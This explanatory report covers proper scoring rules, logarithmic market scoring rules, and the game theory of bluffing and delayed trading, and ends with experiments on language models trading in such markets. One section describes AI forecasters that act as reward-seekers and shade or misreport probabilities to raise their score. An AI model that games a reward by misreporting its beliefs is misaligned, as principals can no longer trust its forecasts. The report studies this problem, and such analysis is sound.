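# When proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty in strategic AI forecasters

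## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and on what assumptions

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by turning the stated probability of an event, and whether the event happened, into a number. Meteorologists, psychologists and economists have used such formulas for decades, and AI developers now use them to test and train forecasting systems. The most widely used rules are *proper*, which means that a forecaster that wants the highest expected score can get it by stating the probability it believes.

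This guarantee is a mathematical result that rests on assumptions a weather forecaster roughly meets. An AI system may break them if it forecasts the same event many times, if people act on its predictions, if it has something to gain besides the score, or if it shares rewards with other forecasters. Whether honest forecasting still earns the best expected score depends on which assumption fails and how.

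In this report, the *principal* is whoever asks for the forecast and sets the reward. The *forecaster* is the person or AI system that reports a probability and receives a score for it. In a 1956 paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy studied how a principal should reward a forecaster. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The first task was to find payments that lead the weatherman to "tell you his actual subjective probabilities".

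### Proper and strictly proper rules

Write q for the probability that the forecaster believes and p for the probability that it reports. A scoring rule gives S(p, 1) if the event happens and S(p, 0) if it does not, so the forecaster's expected score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if, for every q, the report p = q maximizes the expected score. The rule is strictly proper if p = q is always the only report that does so.

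The two best-known examples are both strictly proper. The Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is −(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of the event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (Gneiting and Raftery sum the squared error over both outcomes, which doubles every score but changes nothing else.) The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers train large language models by minimising the negative of this score.

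Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance and considers claiming 90%. Under the Brier score, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.81) = −0.25. Exaggerating by 0.2 therefore lowers the expected score by 0.04, or 0.2². In general, a forecaster who believes q and reports p has an expected score of −q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The report affects only the last term, so any misreport lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from the belief.

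The table gives expected scores for the same belief of 0.7. Its last column shows a *linear* rule, under which the score is p if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The linear rule is improper, even though it pays more for putting more probability on what happens. A forecaster that believes an outcome is 70% likely maximizes its expected payment by reporting 100%. A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose the principal pays 1 whenever the outcome that the forecaster called more likely happens. The same forecaster then has an expected payment of 0.7 whether it reports 0.51 or 0.99, so it has no reason to lie but also no reason to report exactly 0.7.

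### The convex function behind every proper rule

One theorem describes all the proper rules at once. McCarthy stated a version for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the later extensions up to the general form that Gneiting and Raftery proved. For a yes-or-no event, and leaving aside some conditions on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function G, a curve that never bends downward, such that

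S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p) G′(p)  and  S(p, 0) = G(p) − p G′(p),

where G′ is the slope of G. The rule is strictly proper when G is strictly convex, meaning that the curve has no straight stretches. For the Brier score G(p) is −p(1 − p), and for the logarithmic score it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The theorem can be shown on a graph of G, which is a bowl-shaped curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. By reporting p, the forecaster picks the tangent line at p. The line's height at 1 is the score if the event happens, its height at 0 is the score if it does not, and its height at q is the expected score. The curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the expected score is at most G(q), which the forecaster gets by reporting q. Any other report lowers the expected score by the gap at q between the curve and the line.

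The gap between the line and the curve grows slowly near the point where they touch, so a small misreport barely changes the expected score. Under the Brier score, misreporting by 0.01 worsens the expected score by 0.0001. An honest report still has the best expected score, but even a slight outside gain from a small misreport can outweigh the loss.

The height G(q) is the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is q. Under the Brier score it is −0.25 for a belief of 0.5, −0.09 for 0.9 and about −0.01 for 0.99. Both standard rules are symmetric, meaning they treat the event and its absence alike, and under any symmetric, strictly proper rule G is lowest at one half. An honest forecaster therefore expects to score better on more predictable events. A forecaster facing a coin toss would lower its expected Brier score to −0.49 by claiming 0.99. It could expect to score better than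 −0.25 only if the event itself became more predictable.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score, G, is a strictly convex function of its beliefs, so some beliefs always have a higher expected score than others. For ordinary forecasters, this mostly makes them harder to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores may be better for one place or season than another because the weather there is easier to predict. But a forecaster that can choose its questions or influence events has a motive to steer toward beliefs with higher expected scores. The principal can tilt G by adding a payment that depends only on the outcome. This preserves the incentive for honesty and moves the lowest point of G, but she cannot make G flat without losing strict properness.

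Convexity also makes information valuable. If a forecaster at 0.5 can run a test that will move its belief to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, the test raises its expected Brier score from −0.25 to −0.09. In his 1956 paper, McCarthy considered a weatherman who could run costly experiments of this kind, and looked for payments that would lead him to run the ones his client would have chosen. Properness alone guarantees only that the report will match the belief, however poor the belief is.

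### Market scoring rules

A principal who wants the combined judgement of many forecasters can score each of them separately, but she then has to pay them all and merge their answers. A betting market produces a single price, but without a subsidy, rational traders may refuse to trade, since anyone willing to take the other side of a bet probably knows something they do not. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) combines the two approaches in the *market scoring rule*. The market displays a current probability, which anyone may replace. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their new probability minus the score of the one they replaced.

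Each trader pays off the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel. In total, the principal pays the score of the final probability minus the score of the first, however many people trade.

The version built on the logarithmic score, S = b ln p, is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, or LMSR. The number b scales the gains and losses. Suppose b is $100, the displayed probability is 0.5, and a trader who believes the probability is 0.7 moves it there. If the event happens, she gains 100 × ln(0.7/0.5) = $33.65. If it does not, she loses 100 × ln(0.5/0.3) = $51.08. Her expected profit is 0.7 × 33.65 − 0.3 × 51.08 = $8.23. If she moved the probability to 0.9 instead, her expected loss would be $7.14.

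Traders usually see this as buying shares. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, sells shares that each pay $1 if the event happens, and the price rises as people buy. Once traders together hold q₁ shares in the event and q₀ shares against it, they have spent a total of b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b)), up to a constant (Chen and Pennock, 2010, *Designing Markets for Prediction*). In the example, the trader buys 84.73 shares for $51.08. If the event happens, she collects $84.73, for the same profit of $33.65.

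The market maker can lose money, but the principal knows the maximum loss in advance. She loses the most when traders push the probability of the true outcome to 1. With n possible outcomes and equal starting probabilities, that loss is b ln n, which is $69.31 in the example. A larger b makes the price harder to move but raises the maximum loss, and Chen and Pennock describe the choice of b as "more art than science". Delphi, a blockchain prediction market from the company Gensyn, uses LMSR for bets on which AI model will win a competition. According to Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025), a community-funded vault earns the trading fees and covers the market maker's loss. With ten models and b at 100 tokens, that loss could not exceed about 230 tokens.

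### Three meanings of "incentive compatible"

Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. The phrase covers guarantees of very different strength.

Honesty is a *dominant strategy* if it is best whatever the other participants do. This holds for a single forecaster under a proper scoring rule, because its score depends only on its own report and the outcome of the event.

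In the *equilibrium* sense, honesty is each participant's best strategy if the others are honest too. Chen and Pennock give the example of peer prediction, which principals use when nobody can check the outcome, as with the quality of a film. The principal grades each report against the other reports. If everyone else praises every film, praise may well score better than an honest report, so the guarantee depends on what participants expect one another to report.

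Market scoring rules are incentive compatible only in the *myopic* sense, meaning that honesty maximises a trader's expected payoff from her current report if she ignores its effect on later ones. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) explains why. A trader's payoff is the score of her new probability minus the score of the one it replaces. If she trades only once, she cannot change the old score, and a proper rule makes honesty the best way to maximise the expected new one. But a trader who expects to return may do better by bluffing, which means trading against her own information to mislead later traders and then profiting from their errors.

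### The premises

The argument with the touching lines compares one report with another and assumes that everything else stays the same. That assumption consists of five premises.

1. One report counts. The forecaster reports once, and the report has no effect on what it can earn later. Anyone who trades twice under a market scoring rule is outside this premise.

2. The forecaster has no influence on the event. McCarthy wrote this down in 1956, and Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote him as assuming that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". Influence may come through action, or through the forecast itself. In a performative forecast, publication changes the probability of the event, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run. The forecaster's choice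 of p then selects a line and also shifts the point at which to read off its height, and the proof no longer goes through.

3. The forecaster gains nothing from the report except the score. A side bet on the outcome breaks this premise, and so does a principal who prefers confident answers and pays for them.

4. The principal pays each forecaster separately, according to its own score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that proper scoring rules bring out truthful reports when every forecaster receives payment for its score, and they study what changes when forecasters compete for a single prize. Forecasters who pool their rewards are also outside the premise. Relative payment alone need not do harm. If the principal subtracts the average score of the others, a forecaster acting alone cannot alter what she subtracts, and its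 best report stays the same.

5. The forecaster maximises its expected score. Risk aversion is the familiar breach. Suppose the principal pays 1 − (p − y)² dollars to someone who values money by its square root, so that each further cent matters less to him. With a belief of 0.7 he does best to report about 0.65, which narrows the difference between his good and bad outcomes. Hanson adds that the value of money must not depend on the event, a condition that a homeowner forecasting floods would fail. One remedy he mentions is to pay in lottery tickets. When the score sets the chance of winning one fixed prize, a person who maximises expected utility also maximises the expected score.

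### What "strategic" means for an AI forecaster

For a human expert, the fifth premise is a claim about what the expert wants, but for an AI system it can mean two different things.

The system may make the score, or the reward that depends on it, its goal. It then works out which report would obtain the most and gives that report. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls such a system a "reward-seeker". *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning steps.

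Training may instead select reports that score well without any plan on the system's part. Reinforcement learning strengthens the internal computations that led to high reward and weakens others. For example, a system might habitually answer 0.95 when asked whether a large company will still exist next month. That habit can persist because it scored well, even if nothing in the system represents a score. The behavioral selection essay allows for rote patterns like this and gives a theoretical argument that a patchwork of them may be enough to reach the maximum reward when developers use only a few kinds of reward function. More varied training should favour general aims such as seeking reward, since a patchwork does badly on unfamiliar tasks.

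Forecasts made in training may not reveal whether a model shades them through planning or out of habit. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. A planner that had learned to shade its forecasts would stop once shading no longer benefited it, and it might find opportunities that never came up in training, whereas a model acting out of habit would keep shading regardless. The original essay describes one test, in which developers credibly offer a high reward for behaviour they do not want, and a reward-seeker takes the offer.

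The distinction also affects how much we can predict from a theorem. If some lie provably has the highest expected score, a capable planner that understands its situation has a reason to tell it. For a system with trained habits, the proof is informative only if training pushes towards the optimum, which it may not do. Oesterheld and colleagues studied forecasts that influence events, assuming that an AI forecaster has beliefs it can report honestly or dishonestly. In that setting, a forecaster that maximises its expected score will generally misreport. But a training procedure that holds the outcome probabilities fixed while it adjusts the forecast, and then repeats the process, leads under suitable conditions to forecasts that are accurate given their own influence on events.

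## Bluffing and delay in markets with repeated trading

Market scoring rules reward honesty only in the myopic sense, so a trader who expects to return may do better by bluffing or by waiting for others to trade first. Whether she does better depends on how her information relates to theirs.

Chen and colleagues analysed this problem in the smallest market where it arises. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and the market closes. Each trader starts with a private piece of information, called a *signal*, and both know how the signals relate to the event. The market uses LMSR. Both traders want the highest expected profit, and neither has a stake in the event outside the market.

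Bob trades only once, so his best move is to set the price to his honest probability, given his own signal and whatever he infers from Alice's first trade. Alice might not be honest in her first trade, but she will be in her second, because it is her last. By then she can usually work out Bob's signal from his trade, in which case the closing price reflects both signals.

The intermediate scores cancel, so the traders' combined profit depends only on the opening and closing prices. Alice's first trade changes neither price, so it can raise her total profit only by lowering Bob's. Honesty on that trade therefore maximises her total profit only if it minimises Bob's.

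### Two markets with opposite incentives

Profits in this section are in bits because the score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. A trader who raises that probability from 50% to 100% earns one bit.

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, then trade in a market on whether both coins landed heads. The market opens at 25%. If Alice trades first and honestly, she moves the price to 50% after heads and to 0% after tails. With heads, her expected profit is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208 bits. With tails, she is sure to make log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. Her average profit is 0.311 bits. Bob then moves the price to its final value, which leaves Alice nothing more to earn.

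If Alice leaves the price alone, Bob moves it to 50% if his coin is heads and to 0% if it is tails. At 0%, the answer is certain and she earns nothing. At 50%, the answer depends only on her coin, so she earns one bit by moving the price to 100% or 0%. Bob has heads half the time, so waiting earns her 0.5 bits on average.

Now suppose that the event is the result of a single fair coin toss, and that each trader receives a report of it that is correct 80% of the time, with independent errors. The market opens at 50%. If Alice trades first, she moves the price to 80% or 20% and expects to earn 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.278 bits. If she waits, Bob moves the price to 80% or 20% based on his own report. Her report agrees with his 68% of the time, and she then expects to earn 0.117 bits by pushing the price further in the same direction, for example from 80% to 94%. Otherwise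 the two reports cancel out, and she expects to earn 0.322 bits by returning the price to 50%. Waiting therefore earns her only 0.182 bits on average.

| Expected profit in bits | Both coins heads | One coin, 80% reports |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trades before Bob | 0.311 | 0.278 |
| Alice trades after Bob | 0.500 | 0.182 |
| Alice and Bob together | 0.811 | 0.461 |

In the two-coin market, Alice's information is worth more once Bob has revealed his, so their signals are *complements*. In the other market, her information is worth less after Bob trades, because his trade has already revealed part of it, so the signals are *substitutes*. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) illustrate the difference with rain. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements,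 because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither reading alone shows whether they are.

### Why some information is worth more later

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives a short proof that covers both examples, using *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If A is Alice's signal and W is the outcome, I(A; W) is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about W. If B is Bob's signal, I(A; W | B) is the same quantity for someone who already knows B.

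Under LMSR, a trader who reveals a signal earns, on average, exactly the mutual information between that signal and the outcome, given what the market already knows. The reason is that her profit is the logarithm of the new probability of the true outcome divided by the old one, and the average of that logarithm is the definition of mutual information. Alice therefore earns I(A; W) if she reveals her signal before Bob and I(A; W | B) if she reveals it after him. A standard identity gives the difference:

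I(A; W) − I(A; W | B) = I(A; B) − I(A; B | W).

The right-hand side depends only on how the two signals relate to each other, with and without knowledge of the outcome.

In the market with 80% reports, the errors are independent, so someone who knows how the coin landed learns nothing about one report from the other. Statisticians call such signals *conditionally independent*. The last term is then zero, and the difference equals I(A; B), which is never negative. Here it is 0.278 − 0.182 = 0.096 bits, so Alice should reveal her signal early.

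In the two-coin market, the signals are *unconditionally independent*, so I(A; B) is zero. They become dependent once the outcome is known, because if the event did not happen and Alice had heads, Bob must have had tails. The last term is therefore 0.189 bits, and Alice earns that much more by revealing her signal late.

She could also reveal part of her signal, S, at the start and the rest at the end, for a profit of I(S; W) + I(A; W | B, S). With conditionally independent signals, Bob's trade can only reduce the value of what she held back, so her profit is at most I(S; W) + I(A; W | S). This equals I(A; W), her profit from revealing everything at the start. With unconditionally independent signals, Bob's trade can only increase the value of her information, so she does best to hold everything back until the end.

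Kong and Schoenebeck assume that traders may hide information but will not misreport it. The proof by Chen and colleagues for conditionally independent signals also covers traders who lie. It assumes an *equilibrium*, in which each trader's strategy is the best response to the others' and everyone's beliefs fit the strategies in use. Bob therefore knows how often Alice lies but not whether she is lying now, so to him her lies only add noise to her trades. A noisy trade is never more informative than the signal behind it, and with conditionally independent signals Bob earns least when Alice's trade is as informative as possible. Since Alice gains whatever Bob loses, she prefers to be honest.

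### Racing to trade and racing to wait

Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to any finite number of traders and rounds. If the signals are conditionally independent, and each possible signal leads to a different belief, the only equilibrium is for every trader to bet honestly at the first opportunity. They extend the two-trader proof by treating everyone who trades between two of Alice's turns as a single trader in Bob's role.

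If traders' signals are unconditionally independent and someone trades more than once, honest betting is not an equilibrium. This theorem requires that each trader's signal always makes a difference, whatever the others have seen. The two-coin market narrowly fails this requirement, because Alice's coin no longer matters once Bob has tails, but honest betting is not an equilibrium there either. In a market with no fixed last round, the same theorem rules out any equilibrium that reveals all the information within a finite number of trades, because the trader due to reveal the second-to-last piece would rather mislead the final trader and correct the price later.

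This left open what traders would do instead. *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, by Gao, Zhang and Chen, answered the question for markets with a fixed number of rounds and a known order of trading. When signals are unconditionally independent, traders delay revealing their information. If the traders are ranked by when their last turn comes, then in every equilibrium each trader keeps her information to herself until the trader ranked just before her has finished trading.

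For example, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol take ten turns each in rotation. Bob reveals nothing until Alice has taken her tenth turn, and Carol reveals nothing until Bob has taken his. Alice may reveal her signal earlier, but she has no reason to. In the worst equilibrium, the price stays at its opening value for the first 27 of the 30 trades, and all three signals are revealed in the last three. The closing price is still correct, since everyone is honest on their last turn. The delay can therefore harm only a principal who has to act before the market closes, since she may have paid for a price that doesn't yet reflect any of the traders' signals.

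Where forecasters' information comes from gives some idea of which case applies. Chen and colleagues describe customers who each know whether their own copy of a product broke in its first month. The probability of breakage is 1% if the manufacturer used good materials and 10% if it used bad ones. The quality of the materials is already fixed, and each customer has a noisy signal of it, so the signals are conditionally independent. In their other example, an election, each voter knows only their own vote. If people choose their votes independently, the signals are unconditionally independent, and together they determine the outcome. Forecasters should therefore trade early when they have separate noisy signals of the same fact, and wait when each knows one part of what determines the outcome.

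Many real cases fit neither description, since signals can be dependent both before and after the outcome is known. This dependence does not by itself make traders delay. In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen, Reeves and colleagues change the two-coin market so that Bob has no coin of his own. Half the time he sees Alice's coin, and otherwise he sees nothing. Alice should trade honestly at once, because if she waits, Bob will have used her information half the time and her expected profit will fall from 0.311 to 0.156 bits.

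Chen and Waggoner replaced the two kinds of independence with a condition that applies to any signals and any strictly proper scoring rule. They measured a signal's value by how much it raises the expected score. Signals are *strong substitutes* if each one loses value as traders reveal more about the others, even if they reveal only part of a signal or a noisy version of it. Signals are *strong complements* if each one gains value as this happens.

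Partial information matters because one signal can contain both substitutes and complements. Suppose the event has two parts, and each trader's signal includes a copy of the answer to the first part and half of a puzzle about the second. Depending on how much each part is worth, the whole signals may look like substitutes or complements. But the copies are still substitutes and the puzzle halves still complements, so neither strong condition holds. Kong and Schoenebeck mention an earlier result of theirs in which even a single bit behaves both ways, and its owner wants to release part of it immediately and part of it last.

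Chen and Waggoner prove that if signals are strict strong substitutes, meaning that a signal's value falls rather than stays the same as other information becomes available, traders rush to reveal their signals in every equilibrium. If the signals are strict strong complements, traders delay as long as possible in every equilibrium. Both theorems also assume that different signals lead to different beliefs, so that traders can interpret one another's trades. The converses also hold. For example, if signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of trading there is no equilibrium in which every trader reveals their information immediately.

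These conditions depend on the scoring rule, but Chen and Waggoner show that a principal often cannot choose a rule that makes her traders' signals substitutes. She therefore cannot rely on the choice of a proper rule alone to prevent delay. Chen and Waggoner also find that, trivial cases aside, no signals are substitutes under every rule.

### When lying beats waiting

Besides withholding information by waiting, a trader can bluff by making a trade that conveys false information. Chen and colleagues use the original two-coin market to show how bluffing can be profitable. Suppose Bob assumes Alice's first trade is honest. Alice has tails, so she knows the event will not happen, but she moves the price from 25% to 50% as if she had heads. That trade loses her 0.585 bits. If Bob has heads, he concludes that both coins are heads and moves the price to 100%. Alice then moves it to 0% and makes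 an unlimited profit. Bob bears the loss because he gave no probability to what happened, and the principal's loss is still capped.

The profit is unlimited only because Bob was certain, but bluffing can be profitable even when he is not. Suppose the event has a 90% chance if both coins are heads and a 10% chance otherwise. If Alice has tails, she believes the chance is 10%. If she pretends to have heads, she sets the price to 50%, which lowers her expected score by 0.53 bits compared with an honest trade. Half the time Bob has heads and moves the price to 90%, and she then expects to gain 2.54 bits by moving it back to 10%. That averages to 1.27 bits, so bluffing raises her expected score by 0.74 bits overall.

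Chen and colleagues prove that Alice always faces this temptation if Bob trusts her and the signals are unconditionally independent and always make a difference. Alice's initial loss from bluffing depends on the gap between her true belief and the belief she pretends to have. Bob then updates the pretended belief with his signal, Alice updates her true belief with the same signal, and her later profit depends on the gap between the two updated beliefs. Because the relevant measure of distance is convex, this gap, averaged over Bob's possible signals, is larger than the initial one, so Alice's expected profit exceeds her loss.

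If Bob expects bluffs, he will trust Alice's first trade less. To find an equilibrium with bluffing, the paper on bluffing limits Alice to two options for that trade. She can bet honestly, or bet as if she had heads regardless of her coin. With fair coins, the formulas give an equilibrium in which she chooses the first option with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. If she moves the price to 50%, there is a 75% chance that she has heads, so if Bob also has heads, he moves the price to 75% instead of 100%.

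Against this cautious Bob, an Alice with tails expects to earn the same whether she trades honestly or bluffs first. An honest trade earns her 0.415 bits. If she bluffs, she first loses 0.585 bits. Half the time, the price is then at 75%, and she earns two bits by moving it to 0, so her expected total is 1 − 0.585 = 0.415 bits. An Alice with heads also expects 0.415 bits over her two trades. In this equilibrium, Alice earns more than the 0.311 bits she would get by being honest with a Bob who trusted her.

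But she would earn still more by waiting. If she leaves the price at 25%, Bob moves it to 0 if he has tails and to some value x if he has heads. She then moves it to the correct value. Her average profit is ¼ log₂(1/x) + ¼ log₂(1/(1 − x)). The minimum is 0.5 bits, at x = 0.5, so she averages at least that much however Bob interprets her silence. The bluffing equilibrium exists only because she cannot wait in the restricted game.

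Bluffing also wastes money. When Alice moves the price to 50% in the restricted equilibrium, someone who knew her strategy but held no coin would put the event's probability at 37.5%. Bob can profit from that gap without using his own coin. A trader facing well-informed opponents should avoid leaving such a gap, and Gao and colleagues show that no equilibrium of the full three-trade game contains one.

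Well-informed traders may still bluff when their signals are neither conditionally nor unconditionally independent. Gao and colleagues studied the three-trade game in which Alice's signal has two possible values. They showed that in any equilibrium she must trade honestly, wait, or use one particular mixed strategy. In that strategy, she always makes the same bet after one signal, and after the other she sometimes makes that bet and sometimes bets honestly. This is a form of bluffing because the shared bet hides which signal she has. The researchers found an example where honesty is an equilibrium, but they did not prove that every such game has an equilibrium.

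The results so far suggest that the danger from outright lies depends mainly on the other traders. Lying is very profitable against traders who take prices at face value, but withholding information is often the better strategy against traders who expect to be misled. Withholding is also harder for the principal to detect, since a silent trader looks like an uninformed one.

Market scoring rules have the benefit of guaranteeing that a trader's last trade will be honest. The same paper on bluffing examines a market without this guarantee, the *dynamic parimutuel market*, in which everyone who bet on the winning outcome splits the pool of money, so later bets dilute the winnings from earlier ones. Suppose the market opens at 50%, and Alice trades once before someone who knows the answer. If she believes the probability is 80%, she moves the price only to 64%, and if she believes it is 70%,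 she does not trade.

### Making later trades worth less

Delay and bluffing both depend on later profits, so a natural remedy is to shrink them. In *A Strategic Model for Information Markets*, Nikolova and Sami described a market in which one trader profits by manipulating another's beliefs, and suggested extra rules to discourage this. Chen and colleagues developed the idea into a *discounted* LMSR. After each round, in which Alice and Bob trade once each, the market multiplies all later gains and losses by a factor δ between 0 and 1.

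With discounting, waiting earns Alice 0.5δ bits instead of 0.5 in the three-trade version of the two-coin market. If δ is below about 0.62, she does better by trading honestly first than by waiting. When the signals are conditionally independent, honest trading remains the only equilibrium even with discounting.

For longer markets, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much information traders can hold back. The two-coin numbers illustrate the first-round argument for a market in which Alice and Bob take turns without end. Alice can secure an expected profit of 0.311 bits by trading honestly at once. Bob can also expect at least 0.311 bits, because with independent signals nothing Alice does in her first trade can push his expected profit below what he would make by trading alone. Their combined expected profit must therefore be at least 0.623 bits in any equilibrium.

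Let D be the number of bits still missing from the price after the first round. The traders have then earned 0.811 − D, and discounting means that they can earn at most δD more. So 0.811 − D + δD must be at least 0.623, which gives

D ≤ 0.189 / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.5, at most 0.38 of the original 0.811 bits can be missing after one round. With δ = 0.9, the limit is 1.89 bits, which exceeds the original 0.811 and so places no constraint on the first round. By repeatedly applying the same reasoning to what is still missing after several rounds, Chen and colleagues show that the missing information falls towards zero exponentially in every equilibrium. The guaranteed rate is slower when δ is close to 1 or when the signals are strongly complementary.

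This guarantee covers only the price. Chen and colleagues note that traders may still bluff some of the time in equilibrium, even with discounting. In the two-coin market, if Alice had tails and Bob trusted her completely, she could still make an unlimited profit by bluffing, because an unlimited profit remains unlimited after discounting. In the version with chances of 90% and 10%, this bluff stops being worthwhile once δ falls below 0.42. Discounting also has a drawback for the principal, because a trader who learns something important late in the market earns little for revealing it. Heavy discounting therefore suits questions on which traders have their information from the start.

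### Whether the price gets there in the end

Even without discounting, strategic traders may eventually reveal what they know. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 result by the economist Michael Ostrovsky about markets with a finite number of risk-neutral traders and no limit on the number of trades. He found that if a security meets a condition called *separability*, its price converges in every equilibrium to the value that all the traders' information together would justify.

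If an event fails the condition, the price may never reflect what the traders jointly know. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own result, and the event is that exactly one coin lands heads. Together they know the answer, but each believes the probability is 50% whichever way their own coin lands. If the price opens at 50%, neither has any reason to move it. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a *false consensus*.

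A security is separable if no such deadlock is possible, whatever beliefs the traders start from. Whenever the traders' combined information could change the price, at least one trader must have a possible signal that would change it on its own. A security on the event "both coins are heads" is separable. Anyone who sees tails knows that the event will not happen, so the traders cannot all agree on an intermediate probability while tails is still possible. Traders in that market can profit by waiting, but the price cannot stall forever.

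Ostrovsky's result puts no limit on how long the price takes to converge, so it is compatible with the long delays that Gao and colleagues found in markets with a fixed closing time. The price converges to the best forecast the traders' combined information allows, and that forecast may still be far from the actual outcome. The result holds in any equilibrium that exists, but when Gao and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that these markets always have one.

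Kong and Schoenebeck offer a more practical test for conditionally independent signals. If none of n traders could expect to earn more than ε bits by revealing the rest of their information, the price is missing at most nε bits. With five traders who could each earn at most 0.01 bits, no more than 0.05 bits remain hidden. A lack of profitable trades is therefore good evidence that the price reflects what these traders know. This inference can fail when signals are complements. In the exactly-one-head market, no trader expects any profit, yet the price is missing a whole bit.

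### Human traders in the laboratory

The equilibrium results assume that traders know how everyone's signals relate to the event and can reason through one another's strategies. Lian Jian and Rahul Sami tested the predictions with human participants in laboratory markets that used market scoring rules. They varied whether participants' information was conditionally or unconditionally independent, and whether the order of trading was fixed and known to everyone or left open.

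According to Gao and colleagues, the experiment confirmed the predictions about strategic behaviour when traders acted in a fixed order. A fixed order makes it easiest for a trader to work out who will trade after her and what she could gain by waiting. They take the experiment to suggest that behaviour in these markets depends critically on whether participants reason about one another's private information. The same question arises for AI traders, and researchers have begun to test directly how they behave in automated markets.

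## How language models trade in automated markets

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), the economist Galanis tested whether language models can pool private information by trading under LMSR. Three AI traders took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, with one trade per round. They bet on whether a fictional company's profits would exceed one million. The answer depended on three statements about sales, one for each of three countries, and each statement had a 50% chance of being true. Each trader privately learned whether one or two of the statements were true. All three knew how the statements determined the answer, and together they always had enough information to work it out.

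The models keep no memory between trades, so a program wrote each trader a new prompt every round. The prompt contained the price history, the trader's own earlier notes and the prices that various trades would produce. The trader replied with a trade and a private note for use in later rounds, and in half of the markets it could also post a public message. Galanis also varied the starting price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) and the trader's stated goal. Some traders were instructed to maximise profit from the current round and ignore later ones. Others were instructed to maximise total profit and consider how a trade would affect the beliefs of others.

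The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. Its twelve teams used eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

### Four markets of increasing difficulty

The table describes four versions of the market. "Honest prices" are the prices traders would set in the first three rounds if they were honest and drew the right conclusions. The last two columns give the share of markets that closed within 0.1 of the true value.

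| Version | The event happens if | True facts | Honest prices | Correct, January | Correct, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are true | three | 0.75, 1, 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| Medium | all three are true | two | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 69.3% | 100% |
| Hard | all three are true | three | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 44.0% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | exactly two are true | three | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 18.7% | 16.7% |

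In the Easy version, the first trader knows that one fact is true, so an honest trade moves the price to 0.75. The second trader infers that fact from the price, combines it with its own and moves the price to 1. Medium and Hard use the same rule and differ only in what the third trader learns. In Medium, its fact is false, which settles the answer whatever the others did. In Hard, its fact is true, so it must work out from earlier prices that the other two facts are also true.

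The Very Hard version adapts a well-known puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. There are three facts, A, B and C. The first trader is told whether B and C are true, the second whether A and C are true, and the third whether A and B are true. All three facts are true, so the first two honest prices are both 0.5. The first trader would have moved the price to 0 if B and C were both false, so the others can infer that at least one of them is true. If the second trader had seen that A was true and C was false, it would have concluded that B was true and moved the price to 1. It leaves the price at 0.5, so the third trader can infer that C is true. The third trader already knows that A and B are true, so it moves the price to 0.

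In the first wave, the median market probability of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the Easy and Medium versions, 0.73 in the Hard and 0.5 in the Very Hard. Galanis compares this with experiments on people, who rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about one another. The models could describe the hat puzzle when he asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it in the market.

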